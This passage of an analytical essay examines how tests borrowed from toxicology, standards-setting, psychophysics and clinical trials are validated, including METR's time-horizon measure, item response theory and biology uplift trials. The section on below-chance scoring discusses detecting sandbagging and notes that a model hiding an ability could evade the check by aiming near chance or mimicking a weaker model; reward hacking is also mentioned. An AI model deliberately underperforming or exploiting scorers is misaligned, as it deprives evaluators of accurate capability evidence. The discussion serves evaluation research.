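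In the mouse test, researchers apply the chemical to the ears of four or five mice on three consecutive days. After two days of rest, they kill the mice and measure how fast cells are multiplying in the lymph nodes near the ears. The cells multiply before an allergy develops, so the mice never suffer the reaction. Researchers usually count a chemical as a sensitiser if the cells multiply at least three times as fast as in untreated mice.

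The proposal went to ICCVAM, a committee of US federal agencies that coordinates the validation of alternatives to animal tests. The test's supporters supplied the data, and an independent panel met in September 1998 to judge them. The panel evaluated results for 209 chemicals, with guinea pig results also available for 126 of them and human results for 74. ICCVAM's *The Murine Local Lymph Node Assay* compares the original and revised rates of agreement with guinea pig tests, which shows that the panel did not simply accept the submitted figures.

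The panel had to decide whether to compare the mouse test with the guinea pig tests or with human results. Agreement with the guinea pig tests shows that regulators could switch tests without changing many decisions. Human results are closer to what regulators care about, but there are fewer of them. The mouse test agreed with the guinea pig tests more often than with the human results, but both kinds of test predicted the human results about equally well. A field that assumes its old test is always right would count some of that test's errors as errors in the new one.

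According to NICEATM's *1998 Peer Review Panel Meeting*, the panel found the mouse test a valid alternative to the guinea pig tests. It used fewer animals, took less time and gave information about how the response changes with dose.

That approval did not cover later versions of the test. The original used a radioactive label to track the multiplying cells, and some laboratories wanted to avoid radioactivity. ICCVAM convened a new panel and reported its conclusions in the *Independent Scientific Peer Review Panel Report* (2008). According to The Rose Sheet's *ICCVAM’s LLNA report available*, a panel that met the following year supported two non-radioactive versions with limitations. The panel would support a third only if different laboratories got sufficiently similar results and an audit confirmed the submitted data.

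Trials across laboratories test whether a method works for people other than its developer. Several laboratories receive the same chemicals, ideally under code names, and follow the same written instructions. If only the developer's laboratory gets the right answers, the method may depend on a skill or habit that nobody wrote down.

ICCVAM also backed a reduced version of the test that uses 40% fewer animals, but only where regulators don't need dose-response information (quoted in Citeline's *ICCVAM vouches for rLLNA*). A company can therefore use it to find out whether an ingredient causes allergies, but not how much of the ingredient is safe.

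ICCVAM considers the expert panel's report together with public comments and the views of an advisory committee, then makes a recommendation. Agencies such as the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency have 180 days to respond, according to Citeline. The deploying field therefore decides whether to use the test, but it must wait until independent scientists have published their assessment.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes guidelines for testing chemicals, so that a company doesn't have to repeat a test for each member country. Its principles of validation are in the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance*. The OECD wrote them for biological tests but thinks they may apply to other methods.

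The OECD is now revising that document after about 20 years of use. Zuang (2023) presented a proposal to vary the amount of validation with the context of use. Harrill (2025) described draft criteria for deciding whether a method is ready for an expensive validation study, with separate templates for laboratory and computer methods. The FDA's March 2026 draft guidance on non-animal safety tests for drugs also emphasises context of use, along with relevance to human biology, according to PharmTech (2026).

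### Who gets a seat on the committee

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits many of the organisations that write US standards, requires them to let anyone directly and materially affected by a standard take part in writing and approving it. They may not impose undue financial barriers, require people to become members before they can vote or set unreasonable technical qualifications.

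ANSI also requires a balance of interests. A committee typically sorts its members into categories such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Under ANSI's usual criteria, no category should hold a majority of the seats. For safety standards the limit is one third, so producers could hold at most 4 seats on a committee of 12.

Counting seats can miss some kinds of influence. If the four producers also pay three "general interest" consultants, the committee passes the numerical test even though seven of its twelve members are producers or paid by them. ANSI therefore has a separate rule against *dominance*, which means using superior strength or influence to prevent fair consideration of other views. But the organisation doesn't have to test for dominance unless an affected person complains in writing, so the rule depends on outsiders noticing the problem and having time to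 pursue it.

These rules guard against self-interest much better than against missing expertise. A committee could balance producers, users and members of the public and still include nobody who understands statistics. If the test is borrowed, the committee could also include nobody from the field it came from, because interest categories don't correspond to disciplines.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) partly remedies this by having its technical committees set up *liaisons* with other committees that work on related subjects. National standards bodies vote on the committees. Liaison representatives can attend meetings and comment on matters within their own committee's competence, but can't vote. If a committee were writing a standard for fever screening at airports, experts in temperature measurement could warn it about cold skin or badly calibrated devices, but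 couldn't block the standard. That seems a reasonable role for the field a test comes from, provided that the committee has to answer the warnings.

The OECD gives outside groups a more active role. Animal-protection organisations take part in its test programme through a coalition called ICAPO. In August, ICAPO (2026) reported that members from the PETA Science Consortium, together with the United States, had got a project on detecting airway irritation without animals added to the programme. Animal-protection groups want non-animal methods to succeed, and chemical companies want cheap ones. The OECD handles such interests by bringing people with several of them into the same discussion, since it would struggle to find experts who had none.

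### Slowness, cost and industry influence

The most common complaint about these procedures is that they take too long. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that the FDA's biomarker programme had accepted 61 projects by July 2025 but qualified only eight biomarkers, the latest in 2018. About half the projects had not got beyond the letter of intent. The agency qualified three more biomarkers in the last two months of 2025, bringing the total to 11, according to the Pink Sheet.

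Two former FDA officials defended the pace at a 2026 meeting described by Friends of Cancer Research (2026). Janet Woodcock said evidence is the limiting factor for new biomarkers. Richard Pazdur called speed "a very sophomoric aim" and preferred efficiency.

The figures partly support Woodcock, since applicants took a median of 32 months to prepare their plans after the FDA accepted their letters. But missing evidence is a poor explanation for the delays at the first stage, where the agency only has to assess a short letter. The median review of the 12 letters submitted since the 2020 guidance took 13.4 months, more than four times the target.

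Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) points out that individual companies or consortia pay for evidence that then becomes available to everyone. A company may therefore prefer to wait for a competitor to do the work, or to get the biomarker accepted for its own drug and keep the data private. The FDA encourages applicants to form consortia, which spreads the cost, but companies can still gain by waiting.

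Members of standards committees are mostly volunteers, so even if participation is free, somebody has to pay for their time and travel. A large company can treat this as a business expense, but a university researcher or a small charity often can't. ANSI's limits on seats keep companies from outvoting everyone else, but companies may still do most of the drafting because they can spare the staff.

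Defenders of industry participation reply that companies often have the most relevant experience and data. Ten of the 19 members of the working group behind the 2026 proposals for the FDA's programme worked for drug companies, a majority that ANSI's usual criteria would not allow on a standards committee. The group's complaint about delays is credible because anyone can check it against the FDA's public records. Its request for evidence requirements that vary with risk deserves more scrutiny, since drug companies would benefit from lower requirements and patients would bear much of the harm if a biomarker proved misleading.

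## Who can validate AI evaluations borrowed from psychophysics?

Psychophysicists measure how a person's responses change as a stimulus changes. To test hearing, a researcher plays tones of different loudness many times and records how often the listener detects each one. The share of detected tones rises with loudness along an S-shaped *psychometric curve*, from nearly none of the faintest tones to nearly all of the loudest. The researcher usually reports the loudness at which the listener detects half the tones, and sometimes how steep the curve is at that point.

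Some listeners claim to hear tones that they don't, and others are reluctant to guess. Researchers address this with a *forced-choice* test, in which they play a tone in one of two time slots and the listener has to say which. Someone who hears nothing will be right about half the time, however confident they sound.

*Psychometrics* applies similar curves to abilities such as skill in mathematics. Nobody can turn up the difficulty of an exam question with a dial, so specialists work it out from how candidates did. In *item response theory*, they estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a common version of the formula:

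probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and the candidate's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

Most AI evaluators report the percentage of correct answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that this implicitly relies on the older classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus random error and every question as equally informative. Under item response theory, two models with the same percentage can get different ability estimates because they missed different questions.

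The researchers who developed the roadside eye test also called it "psychophysical", but AI evaluators have borrowed more of the mathematics of psychophysics. The best-known example is METR's time horizon.

### The time horizon

METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person the way a hearing researcher would use loudness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

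The curve has the same form as the one for exam questions:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

In this formula, d is how many times the task's length would have to double to reach the 50% horizon, and s is the slope per doubling. Suppose a model has a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so s × d is 1.2 and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so d is −2 and the probability is about 23%.

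The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Sixty minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes, so a model with a one-hour horizon would fail one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, though many people misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

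### How uncertain the horizons are

A hearing researcher needs some tones that the listener misses. METR similarly needs tasks that a model fails, and it has been running out of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

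In March, METR (2026) published a check of its own statistics. It had just corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The check showed that a model's estimated horizon can fall when the model does better, which should not happen with a measure of ability. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The logistic curve normally predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

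Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by up to 100%. These changes generally stayed within METR's intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is weak evidence of robustness. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length. When it launched version 1.1 of the test in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Correcting for random error in the times might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR warns against relying on this figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting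 for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The two corrections would move the figures in opposite directions, so neither is a good reason to assume that the published figures are too high or too low.

ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, each model's horizon is wrong but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The January version put the doubling time at 131 days. Someone who wants to know whether AI is improving quickly can probably rely on that trend. A company that planned to tighten security once a model reached a 40-hour horizon would need the horizon itself to be accurate, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

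Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty depend on how long a task takes humans in whatever way fitted best, as long as longer tasks never became easier. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

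Their estimates predicted the results of unseen tasks better than the standard method did. Most of the improvement was for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems. The finding still matters because METR keeps adding longer tasks, and nobody knows whether difficulty will rise steadily with their length.

### Critics of the tasks and METR's replies

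*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, objects to drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every two-to-four-hour task and this pulled the curve down. METR largely accepts that it has too few long tasks, and its intervals include this uncertainty. People who share images of the chart often don't mention the intervals.

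Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI progress, objects that 50% success is a low bar. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* asks for results at 95% or 99%, because current AI lacks reliability. In January, METR (2026) explained why it can't supply a 99% horizon. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons do, which is plausible but still an extrapolation.

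Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from leading universities. These credentials answer doubts about their competence but not about how typical they are. METR agrees that the tasks are unrealistic, since they are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work usually depends on context and other people. It also found that models do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

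Data from inside AI companies could help settle how much this matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October. Testing criterion validity requires this kind of outside comparison. But the companies whose products are judged by the test hold some of the best evidence about it, and they decide what to publish. Naam made little use of data from Anthropic because it had released less detail.

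METR's latest version addresses some of these criticisms. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the full title they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

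The new tasks seem closer to real research, but people have to judge whether an evaluation is "useful", and they may disagree. Automatic scoring avoided this problem. Psychometricians have long experience with it and use measures of agreement that correct for chance. The correction matters because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading them, will still agree 82% of the time. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) looked at 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failures, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field, but it suggests that many evaluators skip a check that psychologists would consider routine.

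### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists also use forced-choice tests when someone may be faking memory loss, for example to win compensation. The psychologist shows the patient a series of pictures, then puts each one next to a new picture and asks which the patient saw before. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right probably recognises the pictures and is deliberately choosing the wrong ones.

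Evaluators can apply the same reasoning to a model that may be hiding what it knows. For example, a model might answer 100 two-choice questions about virology and get 35 right. Guessing would give an average score of 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so 35 is three standard deviations below average. The probability of getting exactly k right by guessing is the number of ways to choose k questions from 100, divided by 2^100. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 35 gives the probability of guessing 35 or fewer correctly, which is about 0.18%.

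Guessing is therefore a poor explanation, but the model may not have failed deliberately. If the answer key is wrong on many questions, a knowledgeable model will score below chance by answering honestly. A virologist could find those errors. Refusals can also lower a score below chance if the evaluators count them as wrong answers. A model that refuses 40 questions and guesses the other 60 will get about 30 right without knowing any virology. Someone has to read the responses, or at least count the refusals separately.

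The 0.2% also assumes that the 100 answers are independent. Suppose the test has 20 questions, each in five different wordings, and the model gets either all five versions right or all five wrong. A score of 35 then means 7 questions right out of 20, and a guesser gets 7 or fewer right about 13% of the time. Asking a model the same thing repeatedly has a similar problem. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

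Evaluators who run many tests should also expect an occasional false alarm. Among 500 tests of models that are purely guessing, about one will produce a score of 35 or lower.

A score near 50 proves little either way, because the model may know no virology, or it may know every answer and choose at random or always pick the first option. A model hiding an ability would be harder to catch if it aimed for 50 rather than 35, and harder still if it matched the score of a slightly weaker model. The below-chance test catches only underperformance that is both large and clumsy, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is trying its best.

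Clinicians partly solve this by setting the cut-off well above chance, because patients with real brain injuries have taken the same tests and most of them still do well on easy ones. A patient who scores above 50% but worse than people with severe injuries still looks suspicious. Evaluators have no such comparison group for a new AI model. Models do sometimes fail tasks that people find trivial, as Opus 4.6 did on METR's short tasks, so a surprising failure may reflect a real lack of ability. Evaluators could train some models to hide a known ability and see whether the test detects this. AI engineers would have to do this and judge whether a model trained to hide an ability behaves like one that started hiding it by itself.

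### What a psychometrician can and can't check

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions that anyone who uses time horizons should be able to answer:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones?
2. Is one number for ability and one for difficulty enough to describe how a system does on a task?
3. Does human time mean the same thing across tasks, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does human time predict which tasks AI systems fail?
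5. Do equal jumps in the horizon mean equal gains in ability?

They assume that the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes and test only the last two. That limit makes sense for two statisticians working from a table of results. Because METR had published its data, they could check the fit of the curve, the independence of repeated runs and the stability of the estimates without running a model. But they couldn't tell from the table whether fixing a bug in a small test program resembles an engineer's ordinary work.

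*Contamination*, where a model has seen the test material in training, requires both kinds of expertise. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When it left out the public ones, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed little. A statistician could find that gap but couldn't explain it. METR traced it mainly to five tasks about optimising machine-learning systems, and noted that the model is good at such work generally. METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised these tasks, and Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public ones. The explanation seems reasonable, but it partly relies on a statement from the company whose model was tested.

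Elicitation is even further from a psychometrician's training. Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses the software that supplies the model's tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards, it checks whether the model ran out of its text allowance and reviews suspicious successes for *reward hacking*, which means passing by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Without this review, the final table would show a 1 for both real successes and those achieved by cheating.

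Unlike an exam, where the subject is obviously the pupil, an AI evaluation could be testing the bare model, the model with its tools and instructions, or the version with safety filters that the public uses. Jo and Wilson show why this matters statistically. They write a model's score on a question as its true score plus separate effects of the wording, the settings and the surrounding context, and random error. Repeating the test averages out only the random error. If a certain wording lowers a model's score by ten percentage points, a thousand repetitions with that wording will give a very precise score that is ten points too low.

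### Whether theories of human ability fit AI

Jo and Wilson think the problem is more basic than a few missing terms. Theories of human testing assume that mistakes are random and unrelated to one another once ability is taken into account. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because rephrasing or reformatting a question can change the result. Other human measures, such as response time, lose their meaning when applied to AI. A person who answers slowly is probably finding the question hard, but a model may respond slowly because the server is busy.

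They don't want evaluators to abandon psychometrics. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state and justify their theory of what a score measures. That would give outside specialists a specific theory to criticise, even if nobody agrees on the right one.

Psychologists use *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying abilities that explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, finds that when researchers apply this method to language models, the main "ability" they extract is largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Psychologists would have no reason to expect this, since people don't have parameter counts. Computer scientists' usual models include size but ignore measurement error.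 Kearns combined the two approaches and predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the computer scientists' method did. This is fairly direct evidence that neither discipline's standard tools are enough by themselves.

Item response theory also assumes that more of the measured quality always helps. This is reasonable for mathematical skill, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that it fails for *propensities*, tendencies such as avoiding risk. A model that accepts every gamble or refuses every gamble will make bad decisions. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a hill-shaped one, so that success is most likely when the tendency lies within a suitable range. Tendencies they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with ability worked better than using either alone. This is particularly relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations,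 because a model that deliberately fails questions it recognises as dangerous may do worse as it gets better at recognising them.

Some researchers want to create a new discipline instead of repairing the old one. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose replacing single scores with a profile of each AI system, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how easily users can sway it and whether its behaviour drifts over time. Testers would keep generating new questions, because models can learn a fixed test. The proposal doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI systems have minds. Both authors work for the company Evolutionairy AI. A field that both invents the profiles and certifies them would have the same conflict of interest as the promoters of voiceprints.

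Even a well-designed profile would need people from outside psychometrics. A psychometrician could show that a system's results had changed since last month, but an AI engineer would have to find out whether the developer had changed the model, its instructions or only the software around it.

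## Who can validate AI evaluations borrowed from medicine?

Comparing patients who take a drug with patients who don't can easily lead a doctor to the wrong conclusion, because the two groups may have differed from the start. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers assign the drug at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The *control group*, which doesn't get the drug, shows what would have happened without it.

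Evaluators use the same design in uplift trials, with access to an AI model in place of the drug. In its 2025 trials, Anthropic gave the control group internet access, which it considers the most easily accessible alternative to AI. If the control group had no sources, the model would get credit for everything people could have looked up.

Medical researchers also name their main outcome, the *primary outcome*, in a public register before they see any results. This prevents them from testing many outcomes and reporting only the one that came out best. If they tested 20 unrelated effects of a useless drug at the usual 5% level, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one looked like a success. AI evaluators have also adopted *substitute endpoints*, which are easily measured stand-ins for what people care about, as blood pressure is for strokes.

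### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The instructions gave goals but no methods.

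Seventy-seven people were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

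Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code names, and the laboratory mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. Otherwise, assessors who expected AI to help might have judged the AI group's borderline results generously.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The table gives each difference in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

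| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

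Every interval includes zero. Cell culture came closest to a clear result. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the AI group did significantly better at it (79.7% against 62.5%), though I am cautious about this subgroup result.

Counting only the people who stayed partly undoes the random assignment, because having AI may have affected who stayed. Hong and colleagues also made several comparisons, including this one, without correcting for how many they made.

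They also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

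A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, which gave them 90% power with about 75 people in each group. The tasks proved much harder than they had expected.

Their figures are enough to work out what the trial could have detected. They used a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total:

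smallest detectable difference = 2.487 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/76 + p₂(1 − p₂)/77)

Here p₁ is the internet group's success rate, 0.066, and p₂ is the AI group's. The two sides are equal when p₂ is about 0.20. The standard error is then 0.054, and 2.487 times that is 0.134, or about 13 percentage points. The researchers' exact test is stricter when successes are rare, and raises the required difference to about 15 or 16 points. About 17 of the 77 AI users would therefore have had to complete the core tasks, when about five would have done so without AI.

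Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The confidence interval is more informative now that the results are in. Its upper end is 6.9 points, so a rise of 15 points looks unlikely, but a doubling from 6.6% to about 13% is just inside the interval. The trial is evidence against a very large effect, but people who cite it as proof that AI didn't help are overstating it. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 250 people in each group, or closer to 280 with the exact test.

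Medicine's usual standards also have different consequences in AI evaluation. If a drug trial finds no significant benefit, the drug normally stays off the market, but if an uplift trial finds no significant effect, a company has an argument for releasing its model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. This would prevent many false claims that AI helps, but a two-sided test at that level would have raised the smallest detectable difference in this trial to about 21 points. For a safety decision, it would be better to agree beforehand how much uplift is tolerable, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that amount. Medical researchers do something similar when they test whether a new drug is at worst slightly less effective than an old one.

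Some researchers reject this approach. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for them because nobody needs a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description is useful when so few people finish. But companies use such results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they need some idea of how wrong the numbers could be.

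### A company trial and a written test

Uplift trials by AI companies have been rare and small. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, of seven companies, had reported a trial. Each group in that trial had 8 to 10 people, who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

In 2026, Anthropic reported a newer trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. That threshold is cautious, because a group could meet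 it even if its typical protocol still contained a critical error.

Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, which had six people. In a group that small, one person who makes nine more errors than expected raises the average by 1.5. Users of the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than users of its successor, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences in conditions may have affected the results. It also stresses that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

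The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical knowledge too, mostly about why experiments go wrong, but test-takers don't have to write a protocol or handle equipment. Experts averaged about 22% on it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%.

In Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the VCT, but the biologists who used the model wrote protocols with several fatal errors. Both results can be true because answering a question about one experiment is easier than getting every step of a long procedure right. Someone who saw only the VCT score would probably have expected better protocols.

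Scores reported under the same test name may not be comparable either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't need images, and warns readers not to treat them as results for the full test.

### When the marker improves and the patients die

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors regarded these as a warning of sudden death. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to test whether they did.

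*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) gives the results for 1,498 patients, of whom 755 took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also set off more dangerous rhythms, which the count of extra beats did not capture.

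A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, had the same problem. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still being monitored had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 people who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, which was true of the heart rhythms they recorded, but they could record them only in patients who were still alive.

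A written virology test is a surrogate endpoint for laboratory skill. Virologists tend to learn the facts and the practical work together, but a novice who copies a model's answers may not have learned either.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) on biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no such gain in the laboratory. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast doesn't show exactly how misleading written tests are, but it is a good reason not to treat a written score as an estimate of laboratory success. AI may also have a harmful side effect. Joe Torres, a researcher on the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

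In CAST, trusting the substitute measure would have meant giving patients a deadly drug. A written test that exaggerates what AI can do leads to unnecessary safeguards, which is usually a less harmful mistake. This supports SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, which defends written tests as cheap, easy to repeat and able to rule capabilities out. A model that can't answer basic questions about failed experiments probably can't coach a beginner through them.

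But leading models now pass many of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule much out. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still distinguish between models. The research group Epoch AI complained in 2025 that companies' biology evaluations were often opaque and arguably missed important physical obstacles, and thought that trials in real laboratories were probably necessary. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that companies usually don't explain why strong results on biology tests are compatible with safety. A company can partly answer this by stating which score would have been alarming, as Anthropic did for its protocol trial, but it would also have to explain why it chose that score.

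### What each kind of expert can judge

A trial statistician could do all the power calculations without knowing any biology, and could also check whether changes made during a trial could have favoured one group. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered the standard for success at virus production to a fifth of the original after the laboratory work ended. They didn't yet know who had been using AI, so they couldn't have chosen a standard to suit the result they wanted. They based the new standard on what their own staff could achieve with the supplies that participants had, but a biologist has to judge whether it was still a fair test of skill.

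Laboratory biologists can also find errors in what a trial recorded. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. By the new count, only 29 people chose both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

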